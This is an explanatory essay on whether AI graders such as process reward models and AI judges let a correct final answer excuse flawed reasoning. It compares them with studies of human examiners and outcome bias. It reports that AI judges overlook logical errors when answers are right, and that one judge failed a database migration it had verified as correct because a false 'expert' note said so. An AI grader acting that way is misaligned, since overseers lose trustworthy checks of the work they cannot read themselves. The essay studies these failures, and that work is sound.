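# Do process reward models and AI judges anchor on final answers the way human graders do?

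## Steps, final answers, and what it means to anchor on an answer

A solution to a mathematics or physics problem consists of steps and a final answer. Examiners usually want to judge the two separately, since a pupil can reason well but copy a number wrongly, or reason badly and still get the right answer. AI developers now need the same judgement on a much larger scale, because language models write solutions and other models grade them. Both human and AI graders can let the final answer influence how they judge the steps. Psychologists have studied a broader form of this tendency in people since at least the 1980s, while most of the direct tests on AI graders date from 2026.

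Suppose half of a class of 24 are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are doing homework. How many are doing homework?

| Solution | Working | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A: sound steps, right answer | 24 ÷ 2 = 12 reading; 24 ÷ 3 = 8 at board games; 12 + 8 = 20; 24 − 20 = 4 | 4 |
| B: sound method, one slip, wrong answer | 24 ÷ 2 = 12 reading; 24 ÷ 3 = 8 at board games; 12 + 8 = 20; 22 − 20 = 2 | 2 |
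| C: flawed steps, right answer | 24 ÷ 2 = 12 reading, which leaves 12; 12 ÷ 3 = 4, so 4 are doing homework | 4 |
| D: flawed steps, wrong answer | 24 ÷ ½ = 48; 48 ÷ ⅓ = 144 | 144 |

The problem and Solutions A, B and D are lightly reworded from the grading instructions given to AI models and human volunteers in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's rubric (written criteria with marks attached) gives A 3 marks out of 3, B 2 marks and D none. The paper's own example of a right answer with bad working is A with its lines scrambled, which earns 1 mark.

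Solution C has a more obvious fault. It counts a third of the 12 remaining pupils as doing homework, which nothing in the problem supports. The final answer is correct only because of the particular fractions used. If a quarter of the class played board games, the same working would give 3, but the correct answer would be 6. An answer-preserving flaw is an error or gap like this one that leaves the final answer correct.

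### Four kinds of grader

A human marker reads the whole page, often with a rubric and the correct answer (the reference answer) available. If the marks are for reasoning, the marker should score B well above C.

An outcome reward model is trained to predict whether a whole solution reaches the correct final answer, so if it works as intended, it scores C above B. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the score as r = R(p, τ), where p is the problem and τ the complete sequence of steps. During training, each solution is labelled 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, attached that label to every step, so the three faultless lines of a solution like B would each count as "incorrect". Yet the model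 they trained this way agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the outcome labels it had learned from. They thought this might be specific to their dataset of grade-school word problems.

A process reward model (PRM) gives each step its own correctness score, rᵢ = R(p, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ), based on the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. To get labels, Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in a solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. Under this scheme, B's first three steps count as correct and its fourth as incorrect, while C's steps count as incorrect from "12 ÷ 3 = 4" onward.

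The formula doesn't include a final answer that has not yet appeared, so a PRM scores early steps without it. The PRM therefore seems to be the grader least exposed to the answer. The answer can still affect scores through training, for instance when developers label a step by how often sampled continuations from it reach the correct result. It can also affect the overall score when users reduce the step scores to one number. Sun and colleagues failed any solution whose lowest step score was below 0.5. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the score of the last step, which commonly states the answer.

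An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade a whole solution. Some studies call it a monitor, a critic or a verifier. Liu and colleagues class it as the most common kind of "generative" reward model, which writes text from which the user extracts a score. Like the human marker, it receives the problem, the steps and the answer before it writes anything. It can often solve the problem too, so it may be able to check whether 4 is right even when the reference answer is hidden.

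Human markers mostly mark pupils' work, but artificial graders have other uses too. One is choosing among sampled solutions. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to help pick the best. Liu and colleagues describe two more: filtering model-written solutions before they become training data, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

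Reward models, rubrics and AI judges are also used for oversight, where they apply human criteria to solutions that no person will read. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that human evaluation becomes more expensive as chains of reasoning grow longer, and that on tasks near or beyond expert difficulty, people may themselves need a model's help to find the errors.

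Solution C is the case that matters most for oversight. Where a reference answer exists, a simple program can catch B and D. Uesato and colleagues observed, in discussing teaching and safety, that bad reasoning is easy to filter out when it ends in a wrong answer and much harder when it ends in a right one. A step grader that is swayed by the final answer therefore adds least on solutions like C.

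### Answer-anchoring and its neighbours

Answer-anchoring means giving the final answer more weight in judging the steps than it deserves as evidence about them. If E is everything a grader has learned from reading the steps, then learning that the answer is right should move the grader's confidence that the steps are sound from P(sound | E) to P(sound | E, right). The grader anchors to the extent that the verdict moves further than that. This can happen in either direction, as when a grader passes C because its answer, 4, is correct, or gives B almost no credit because its answer, 2, is wrong.

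Two existing terms cover part of this behavior in AI judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores logical errors in the steps and attends only to whether the result is correct. This term covers only the cases where anchoring makes a judge too lenient. Sun and colleagues come closer to a claim about mechanism with "answer confirmation bias", in which the model works out the answer, finds it in the solution, and then overlooks or excuses errors in the steps.

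The wider human tendency is outcome bias, judging a decision or method by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to go ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients, and told them either that the patient recovered or that he died. Outcomes like these depend heavily on chance. The answer in a worked solution depends on chance much less, because it normally follows from the steps, so a right answer is probably stronger evidence of good reasoning than a patient's survival is of the doctor's good judgement. Answer-anchoring is therefore harder to prove than outcome bias, since more of the answer's influence is legitimate.

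Hindsight bias concerns judgements of probability. Baron and Hershey cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 finding that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely others would have thought that outcome beforehand. A marker with hindsight bias might feel that "12 ÷ 3" was obviously going to lead to 4. This can affect a judgement of quality, but Baron and Hershey wanted to measure the direct effect of outcome on evaluation, so they told their subjects the probabilities, which left little room for hindsight bias.

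A halo effect occurs when one good impression improves judgments of unrelated qualities, as when neat handwriting raises a mark for logic. AI judges show similar biases. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews work in which they favour fluent prose, citations of authority and attractive formatting. But a final answer carries a good deal of information about whether an argument holds, while handwriting carries little or none. It is therefore reasonable for the answer to have some influence on how the steps are judged, and the question is how much.

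Numerical anchoring is a separate effect, in which a number that someone sees beforehand pulls their own estimate towards it, as when a second examiner can read the first examiner's mark. It comes from a suggested score and can occur without a final answer. The nearest example among AI judges involves a suggested verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge could inspect for itself whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Two judges looked at an identical run, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also received a false pre-screening note from a supposed expert marked the run as failed and scored it 0.70, while the other scored it 0.99.

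### Why a right answer is evidence

Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions have sound reasoning. Suppose too that 95% of the sound ones reach the right answer (the rest lose it to a slip, as B does) and that 20% of the flawed ones reach it anyway. The figures are invented for the sake of the arithmetic. Then 57 sound solutions and 8 flawed ones end in a right answer, and Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | right) = (0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.57 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.88

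So a right answer raises the probability of sound reasoning from 60% to about 88%, and a wrong answer lowers it to about 9%. A grader who has only skimmed the steps has good reason to take the final answer into account.

A grader who never reads the steps and passes every right answer would pass 57 of the 60 sound solutions and fail 32 of the 40 flawed ones, so 89 of the 100 verdicts would be correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, would be 87.5%. But the grader would pass all 8 flawed solutions with right answers, so the false acceptance rate on those solutions, the share of flawed work passed as sound, would be 100%. A good score on an ordinary mix of solutions is therefore weak evidence that a grader reads the steps.

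How much a correct answer should count as evidence of sound reasoning depends heavily on how often flawed reasoning also reaches it. If flawed solutions reached the correct answer 60% of the time, as might happen when there are few options to guess from, a correct answer would raise the probability that the reasoning is sound only to 70%. If solutions with wrong answers have already been removed, every remaining solution has the correct answer, so the answer cannot help separate the 57 sound solutions from the 8 flawed ones. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) examines a measure of model ability with this structure, in which an AI judge must approve the reasoning of solutions that already have the correct answer.

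Baron and Hershey insist that showing that people take outcomes into account does not establish a bias, because an evaluator often knows less than the person who decided, and a bad result can be a fair clue to what that person knew or overlooked. They note that nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that went well. In a 1992 article, Hershey and Baron criticised research on judgement by outcomes for failing to show that such judgement is biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic form of the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and that one can study judgement by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. That seems right, but anyone who wants to call an AI grader defective for judging by outcomes does have to settle whether doing so is a bias.

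A right answer should stop counting as evidence of sound steps once the grader has confirmed a flaw, because P(sound | flaw, right) is then zero. A suspected flaw is harder to handle. Suppose a grader objects to 90% of flawed solutions and mistakenly to 5% of sound ones, with the same rates for right and wrong answers. An objection alone lowers the probability of soundness from 60% to about 8%. If the answer then turns out to be right, the probability rises to about 28%, and it is sensible to recheck the line. But if the grader would raise that kind of objection against only 1 sound solution in 1,000, the probability stays below 1% even when the answer is right.

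The flaw in Solution C is easy to see on a second look. The problem specifies a third of the class, but the working uses a third of the remainder, and no fact about the number 4 can correct that error. An anchored grader either skips that second look or takes it and explains the flaw away.

A mark for reasoning is also different from a prediction of correctness. Someone who only wants the right number from a pile of sampled solutions should use every clue available, and for that purpose C is as good as A. A mark for reasoning measures whether the steps, as written, establish the result. If the grader decides this from the final answer, an exam that also awards a mark for the answer counts the same fact twice, and a developer who pays for step scores gets only what a simple answer check already provides.

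The two tasks also differ in difficulty. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) asks the opposite question, whether the reasoning should influence a judgement of the answer. It notes that grading a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than grading an answer, since the grader has to verify many intermediate steps. A grader that finds the reasoning too hard to assess may well judge the answer instead.

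### Three ways to test a grader

It is legitimate for a grader to give the final answer some weight, so experimenters look for cases where it should count for almost nothing. Baron and Hershey did this by giving their subjects all the information that the decision maker had. Tests of AI graders mostly rely on flaws that a careful reader could find in the text. Tests of this kind use three designs.

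One design crosses the validity of the answer with the validity of the reasoning, which in full gives the four cells of the class problem. If a grader catches D (both invalid) but misses C (flawed reasoning, valid answer), the answer is a likely cause. Sun and colleagues built three of the cells, with 1,001 solutions in C, 861 in D, and 861 in which both reasoning and answer were valid. They left out B (sound reasoning, wrong answer), so their comparison can show whether graders are lenient towards C but not whether they are harsh towards B.

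Another weakness of the crossed design is that the kind of flaw differs from cell to cell. In this dataset, the solutions with valid answers had missing premises, shuffled steps, deleted steps or circular arguments. Those with invalid answers had whatever plausible errors another model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written into them. This difference could explain some of the gap in detection. Sun and colleagues reran the comparison with wrong solutions that matched the writing style of the originals, which controls for style but not for the kind of flaw.

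Changing only the answer while the steps stay fixed removes that problem. Sun and colleagues also did this, taking flawed solutions that a model had passed and raising the final number by one. Any systematic change in the verdict must then come from the answer. But the edit also makes the answer disagree with the steps. If Solution A keeps its line "24 − 20 = 4" and ends with "Final answer: 5", a grader can rightly reject it because the answer doesn't match that line.

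Taşaltı and colleagues deal with this by adding a version in which the wrong value replaces the correct one wherever it occurs. Solution A would now contain "24 − 20 = 5" and end in 5. Because the steps now include a false subtraction, a grader that checks them should accept this version no more often than the inconsistent one. A grader that accepts it more often is rewarding agreement between the steps and the answer.

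The same study also tests the reverse case, changing a number in the middle of the working but leaving the final answer correct. A rise in rejections of these solutions can come only from reading the steps. The edits are mechanical, and Taşaltı and colleagues concede that a lenient reader might take an altered number for a slip. They did not check by hand whether each altered number carried into later steps, so missing an edit is a less serious failure in some solutions than in others.

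The remaining design keeps the solution fixed and changes what the grader is told about it. Baron and Hershey's bypass case works this way, since only the sentence about the patient's outcome differs between versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeats their first experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20. For worked solutions, an experimenter can state a true or false reference answer, supply another grader's verdict, or withhold such information. Because the solution stays the same, this design introduces no inconsistency between the steps and the answer.

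This design cannot easily separate the influence of the answer from deference to whoever supplied it. The judge that failed the database run in *Grounded but Not Immune* was deferring to a supposed expert. A grader that trusts a stated reference answer may be doing something similar, often with good reason, because reference answers are usually correct. Withholding the information may also make little difference to a capable AI judge, which may work out for itself that 4 pupils are doing homework and then grade as if it had been told.

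## How human examiners mark worked solutions

Human examiners, like AI judges that can solve the problem themselves, can compare a solution with the right answer. The mark scheme (an examination board's version of a rubric) gives that answer, and an examiner may have memorised it before opening the script. Researchers have studied how markers then treat the working, mostly by asking small groups of them to think aloud or explain their scores.

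### When examiners read the working

Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, recorded examiners marking GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England and Wales take at about sixteen. They chose a mathematics paper, whose mark scheme awards marks point by point, and a business studies paper, whose scheme describes levels of response. Six experienced examiners in each subject marked three samples of scripts silently, then a fourth sample of five scripts while thinking aloud.

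From the recordings Suto and Greatorex identified five strategies:

- Matching: the examiner compares what is on the answer line with the mark scheme. One mathematics examiner said, "61.49 instead of sixty-nine pounds seventy, so no marks there."
- Scanning: the examiner looks over the whole answer space for a key detail, such as a number or a stage of the working.
- Evaluating: the examiner reads for meaning and judges whether what the candidate wrote is true.
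- Scrutinising: the examiner tries to reconstruct the candidate's line of reasoning, often rereading several times.
- No response: the examiner checks that an apparently blank space really is blank.

Matching is quick and close to automatic. Scanning can be quick or deliberate, and the excerpts of evaluating and scrutinising mix the two.

An examiner who starts by matching first compares the final answer with the mark scheme. If they agree, the examiner awards the marks at once, and if they don't, the examiner withholds them for the moment. The examiner may then move on or use another strategy to look at the working. Suto and Greatorex say this choice depends on whether the question has space for working and whether the examiner considers the marking so far conclusive. A right answer is presumably more conclusive than a wrong one, since a candidate with a wrong answer may still have earned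 marks for method. But Suto and Greatorex give no counts of how often examiners went on to the working after a right or wrong answer.

Scrutinising depends more clearly on whether the response looks right. Examiners do it when a response is unexpected, wrong or different from anything in the mark scheme, to find out where the problem lies or whether the candidate has found a valid alternative. Solution C to the class problem might never prompt this, because its answer, 4, matches the scheme and "12 ÷ 3 = 4" looks like ordinary arithmetic. An examiner could pass C without excusing its error, because the right answer gave them no reason to look for one.

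An examiner who checks the final value and moves on is anchoring on the answer only if the marks are for the reasoning. If the board gives two marks for the correct value, that is the correct way to mark it.

Suto and Greatorex suggest that some judgements start out slow and deliberate and become quick as an examiner gains expertise or confidence. The examiners they interviewed agreed, and several worried that some colleagues made this switch too soon on particular questions. The study was small, four of the examiners did not finish their scripts, and it did not measure how accurate marking was under each strategy. Thinking aloud may also slow markers down or change what they do.

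### Two right answers to one physics problem

In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) interviewed 30 physics faculty from Minnesota colleges and universities, who marked without a mark scheme. Each solved a problem beforehand, then scored five student solutions from 0 to 10, assuming the students were their own and familiar with their marking.

In the problem, someone whirls a stone weighing 18 N in a vertical circle of radius 65 cm and lets go when it is moving straight up. The stone must rise to 23 m above the lowest point of the circle. The task is to find the force the person must exert on the string when the stone passes through that lowest point. Conservation of energy gives v² = 2g × 23, where v is the speed at that point. The string has to support the stone's weight and keep it moving in a circle, so the force is mg + mv²/R, or about 1,292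 N.

The two most interesting solutions are both based on real examination answers. Student D draws a diagram, names the principles and explains each stage, but makes two mistakes. First, D assumes the stone climbs 23 m after release. It leaves the hand 0.65 m above the lowest point, so it climbs only 22.35 m, and D's release speed is slightly too high. D then assumes the stone has the same speed at the bottom of the circle, where it actually moves slightly faster. The two mistakes cancel exactly, and D gets the correct answer of 1,292 N. With only the second mistake, the answer would have been about 1,256 N. D's work therefore contains an answer-preserving flaw, as Solution C does, but much more of D's method is sound.

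Student E reaches 1,292 N in three lines, with no diagram and no explanation. Apart from trivial changes, every equation in E's solution also appears in D's. E may have reasoned correctly, or may have made D's two mistakes without writing them down.

To save time in the interviews, the researchers marked the errors with boxed comments. The markers didn't have to find D's mistakes themselves, so the scores measure only how heavily they penalized mistakes already pointed out to them.

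Thirteen faculty members scored E higher than D, twelve scored D higher, and five scored them equally. Scores varied more between individuals than between types of institution, especially for E. Since D and E have the same answer, the answer cannot explain why a marker preferred one to the other.

Henderson and colleagues then closely analyzed the interviews with the six instructors from a research university. Five said they wanted to see reasoning because it let them diagnose how the student had approached the problem. All six were reluctant to take points off work that might be correct, but felt bound to take them off work that was clearly wrong. Five tended to read correct thinking into a solution that didn't state it. One of them described step by step what E "had in mind", including the appeal to conservation of energy. Another gave E full marks and explained, "It has the right answer.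 It has elements of the right method."

### Burden of proof

Most of the six held all of these attitudes, which conflict when a solution is as brief as E's. Henderson and colleagues describe instructors as resolving the conflict by deciding who bears the burden of proof. An instructor who accepts the burden deducts points only for explicit evidence that the student used incorrect knowledge or procedures, while one who places it on the student gives points only for explicit evidence of correct ones.

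Only one of the six graders put the burden of proof on the student. He thought E's solution could be perfect but saw nothing in it to show that E understood the physics, so he gave E 4 and D 5.5. The other five gave E between 7 and 10. Three of them required students to show their reasoning and took a little off E's score for not doing so, though they still believed E understood the physics.

A bare solution can therefore score higher than an explained one, because D's explanation gives the grader evidence against D, while E's solution gives none against E. The researchers worried that students who compare marks with classmates could reasonably conclude that explaining is risky.

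The final answer still plays a legitimate part in this. A three-line solution has few places where a marker could find a definite error. The most obvious is the last line, where a wrong number would prove that something had gone wrong. If that number is right, a marker who needs proof of an error before deducting points has few other places to find it.

### Teaching assistants, quizzes and homework

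At large American universities, graduate teaching assistants often do the marking. Marshman, Maries and colleagues gave the same solutions, with the errors still boxed, to 43 first-year assistants on a training course (*Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches*, 2020). Each assistant marked both solutions out of ten, once as quiz answers and once as homework. Eighteen of them marked the solutions again after a semester of teaching, and Henderson, Marshman and colleagues compared their quiz marks with the scores the 30 faculty gave (*Instructional Goals and Grading Practices of Graduate Students after One Semester*, 2015).

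| Markers | Mean for D (explained, two cancelling errors) | Mean for E (brief) | Scored E higher | Scored D higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 faculty | 7.7 | 8.0 | 43% | 40% |
| 43 assistants, quiz | 7.1 | 8.3 | 65% | 23% |
| 43 assistants, homework | 6.7 | 7.1 | 58% | 35% |
| 18 of the assistants, quiz, after a semester | 6.6 | 8.3 | 61% | 33% |

The assistants were harder on D than the faculty were, and the two groups treated E almost identically. The researchers suggested that neither group will penalise a student for leaving out the reasoning "if their answer is correct". The condition about a correct answer goes beyond the data, because neither comparison included a version of E's solution with a wrong answer.

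E's average score was 1.2 points lower when the same three lines were marked as homework instead of a quiz, while D's was only 0.4 lower. E's answer was right both times, so correctness doesn't explain the drop. The assistants' comments suggest that they expected more evidence of understanding in homework and made some allowance for quiz conditions. Seventeen of the 43 complained that E's homework gave too little evidence of understanding, but only nine said so about the quiz. Six mentioned time or stress as a reason for leniency in the quiz, and nobody did for homework. One assistant gave E 9 for the homework and 10 for the quiz, and noted that there was no way to know whether E understood the process or had gone wrong as D did.

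Marshman and colleagues also found that about half the assistants mentioned features such as a diagram or a check of the result, but fewer than a fifth let these affect the score. Over 80% marked D on knowledge of physics, but only about 30% did so for E. The researchers think many assistants marked by taking points away for each visible fault. D's faults were in boxes, while E had no visible faults, and many assistants did not count a missing explanation as a fault.

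Yerushalmi, Marshman and colleagues, in *Grading Practices and Considerations of Graduate Students*, sorted the same assistants' reasons by which solution they had preferred. Of the 28 who scored E higher in the quiz, 16 gave reasons, some more than one. Seven thought E's three lines were adequate evidence of understanding, five made allowance for time or stress, and five liked the brevity. Three preferred E even though they said its evidence was inadequate. Of the ten who scored D higher, six gave reasons, and all six said E's evidence was inadequate.

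E's supporters therefore mostly cited the student's apparent competence or their sympathy for a student in a hurry. The correctness category covered both the algebra and the final answer. Of the 28, 43% mentioned correctness when describing E's solution, but only 14% said it had affected E's mark. These reports are weak evidence against anchoring, because people may not notice how much an answer has swayed them, and markers who deduct points for errors have no reason to list what earned the remaining points.

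The averages barely changed over the semester, but some individuals changed their minds. Ten of the 18 assistants gave reasons at the end. Four of these scored E above D, and their average for E had risen from 6.5 to 9.8. All four now cited adequate evidence and the time limit. The other six scored D at least as high as E, and their average for E had fallen from 6.8 to 5.3. All six now objected to the lack of evidence. Only two of them had done so at the start, when others had pointed out that E's answer was correct. So a few assistants at first treated the correct answer as a reason for credit but later wanted evidence as well. One who had loved the solution for having no extra words later found it too hard to follow.

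How much reasoning markers expect students to show also depends on the course. Physics teaching assistants who marked both introductory and quantum mechanics solutions mostly used different criteria for the two. In quantum mechanics they paid more attention to concepts and reasoning, and penalised students who showed no evidence of understanding. Marshman and colleagues suggest that they may be more lenient at the introductory level because these problems are only exercises for a graduate student. A marker who immediately sees the missing steps may not feel that the student needed to write them.

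### Chemistry and earth science

Barney and Macinta (2012), in *Science Faculty Grading Practices on Quantitative Problems*, interviewed ten chemistry and seven earth science instructors and found the same three attitudes, along with a concern for correct units. But 60% of the chemists put the burden of proof on the student, compared with one in six of the physicists whose interviews Henderson and colleagues had analysed. Barney and Macinta speculate that the nature of problem-solving in chemistry may explain the chemists' strictness.

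They also report that, of all 47 instructors, including the physics faculty, 49% (about 23) marked in a way that would encourage students to show reasoning and 34% (about 16) in a way that could be seen as penalising it. Physicists made up 12 of the first group and 13 of the second, which leaves about 11 and 3 of the 17 chemists and earth scientists. On these numbers, a preference for the bare solution was much rarer outside physics, although the instructors in the other fields were presumably marking different problems.

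The samples are too small to support many conclusions about any one discipline. Barney, Petcovic and colleagues (2013), in *Do Our Grading Practices Send the Right Message?*, interviewed nine earth science instructors and found that a third put the burden on the student, compared with 43% of the earlier group of seven. Mutambuki (2010), in *Comparing Chemistry Faculty Beliefs about Student Problem-Solving with Grading Practices*, had ten chemistry instructors think aloud while marking five solutions, and found that some were much more consistent than others in rewarding what they said they valued. These may be the same ten instructors as in the 2012 study, since both projects came from Western Michigan University.

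A larger chemistry study helps separate leniency from the influence of a right answer. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) asked 29 instructors, 22 of them graduate students, to mark real exam responses to conceptual questions that called for an explanation and had no calculated result. The researchers chose responses they expected markers to find partly correct. Some instructors inferred what the student understood, while others marked only what was on the page. One of the second group declined to fill in a student's unstated comparison, reasoning that a marker who knows the right answer can't assume that the student does.

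Among the experienced instructors, those who made inferences gave marks about 11 percentage points higher. For an average response, the statistical model predicts a mark of 57% from an experienced marker who infers and annotates the script, and 48% from one who annotates but reads literally. Making inferences had no significant effect on marks among first-year graduate instructors, and the markers' habits overall explained only a small part of the variation in scores. Still, generous inference raised marks here even though there was no correct number on the last line to prompt it.

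### Anchoring or a lenient standard of proof

High marks for E are therefore poor evidence of anchoring. E wrote so little that the right answer is one of the best clues to E's thinking, and a marker who wants to know whether E understands the physics should use it. A marker who wants to reward a written argument should give E fewer marks, but one who forgives the missing steps is applying a lenient standard of proof. That leniency seems to vary with time pressure, the course and the marker's habits.

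D's marks are a better test, because the graders knew from the boxed comments that D's steps were flawed. Two of the six research-university instructors still gave D 10 and 9.5 out of 10. The one who gave 9.5 called the boxed mistakes "nothing really serious" and imagined the student coming to complain that the answer was right. This looks like anchoring, but either mistake alone would change the force by only about 3%, so a physicist might call them minor even if they hadn't cancelled. The assistants were evidently less forgiving and gave D about 7.

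Herridge and colleagues describe a more direct case from a 2013 paper on science faculty by Heather Petcovic and colleagues. Instructors in that paper might infer from a correct numerical answer that a student knew how to solve a problem, even when the procedure contained mistakes. This nearly fits the definition of answer-anchoring, although an instructor who thought the mistakes were careless could reasonably draw the same conclusion.

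The most suggestive evidence comes from *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric* (Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues, 2017), in which markers had to specify what they were giving credit for. Fifteen assistants marked solutions D and E freely, then with a rubric that gave separate points for stating and for justifying the principles used. The researchers, using the rubric, gave D 6.5 and E 4.0, while the assistants gave them 8.0 and 6.1. For E, 73% of the assistants ticked the rubric item for stating useful principles and 60% ticked the one for justifying them, although E's three lines do neither explicitly.

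Ticking those boxes is a mistake about what is on the page, and a lenient standard alone does not excuse it. More than half of the assistants also complained that the rubric was too constraining, and they were usually uncomfortable deducting points when the final answer was correct. One thought that "the correct answer should be more important than (the process)". Another was sure that a student who got the answer in a quiz without cheating must have done part of the work in his head.

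Even so, the final answer is only one possible cause. The assistant who puts correctness above process disagrees with what the rubric awards marks for, and may have marked accordingly. Another said he used to write solutions like E's and could tell what such students meant, so he may have filled in the steps from the equations and his own experience. Several recalled that nobody penalised them for brief solutions when they were students.

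None of these studies kept the working the same and changed only the answer. In the stone problem, both solutions that every marker saw ended in 1,292 N. A direct test would give some markers E's three lines with a different final number, and a version of D's solution in which the two mistakes don't cancel. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of E's 8 points or D's 7 were due to the right answer.

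## What knowing the outcome does to human judgement of a method

Researchers in psychology and medicine have made the comparison missing from the physics studies. They gave people the same decision, medical case or manuscript with different results, or the same kind of argument with a believable or unbelievable conclusion. They then asked people to judge what led to the result or conclusion.

### The same decision with a different ending

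In the first of their five experiments, Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical cases, nearly all in pairs that differed only in the outcome. The students scored the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The decision to perform a bypass operation averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs, decisions averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Each student saw both versions, which probably shrank the effect, since many remembered and repeated their earlier score.

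Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had scored successes higher than failures, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Real medical decisions rarely come with such exact odds, and the students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than they did. For the third experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore had 40 people judge gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across all the gambles, winning raised ratings by about 10 points. Ratings of people who declined a gamble were about 5 points lower if it would have paid off.

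The 2023 replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each participant only one ending to the bypass case. Ratings of the doctor's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77. These are large effects, but the study used a single scenario, and participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before rating anything, which may have made the outcome more prominent. No group rated the decision without being told the outcome, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

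Unlike the students in the 1988 study, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Their average answer was above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. Only 44 people said it should not, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes the same case, with average ratings of 1.66 for success and 0.88 for failure. The gap was slightly smaller in a later wave. The wording seems to give the successful operation a death rate of 8% and the failed one 2%, which would mean people rated the safer decision lower.

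### Anaesthetists and peer reviewers

Knowing the outcome also affects experts judging work in their own field. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The 112 practising anaesthetists who judged the cases were more likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was temporary.

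A 2010 test by Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues is closer to marking, because the reviewers had errors to find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a note from an association of science editors, reports that 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals each received one of two versions of a fabricated clinical trial. The versions differed only in the main finding, which was a positive result in one and no difference between treatments in the other. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. They also found fewer errors in it, an average of 0.41 against 0.85 in the no-difference version, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. Reviewers scored the identical Methods sections 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version.

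The bias may vary in strength. Discover reports that a later test, which used submissions to a 2015 conference, found a smaller effect than the few earlier studies of this design generally had. The conference's organisers favoured open science, so its reviewers may have been unusually alert to the bias.

### Bad arguments for true conclusions

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked undergraduates whether a conclusion followed from two premises, usually set in a short prose passage. One of their arguments, lightly reworded, was that nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes.

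The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. In a world where the only addictive things are cigarettes and the cheap brands are not addictive, both premises hold but the conclusion is false. The premises do prove that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. Evans and colleagues could therefore vary validity and believability independently by swapping the terms. The invalid argument with the true conclusion corresponds to Solution C in the class problem.

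| Share who accepted the conclusion | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions exactly as often as valid ones. The effect of believability persisted in the second experiment, where one group saw the premises without the surrounding prose, and in the third, where the instructions stressed that people should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically.

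The believability of the conclusion changed acceptance by 53 to 84 percentage points for invalid arguments, but by only 24 to 46 for valid ones. If marking works the same way, a right answer will raise the marks for flawed working more than a wrong answer will lower the marks for sound working. But the materials may explain part of this difference, because people rated the believable conclusions close to the top of the scale and the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

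### Why the outcome sways the judge

People may check less when they like the result. Emerson's error counts are the best evidence for this, since both versions contained the same errors and reviewers of the positive one reported about half as many. But the counts may also reflect which errors reviewers chose to report, not just which ones they noticed. A reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has a reason to list its faults, and one who wants to accept it may notice an error and not mention it.

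Evans and colleagues considered the same explanation for their own results, that people might accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The recordings of people thinking aloud gave it little support. Participants mentioned the conclusion but neither premise in 43% of the problems with believable conclusions and 38% of those with unbelievable ones. This gap is in the predicted direction, but Evans and colleagues thought it much too small to explain the difference in acceptance.

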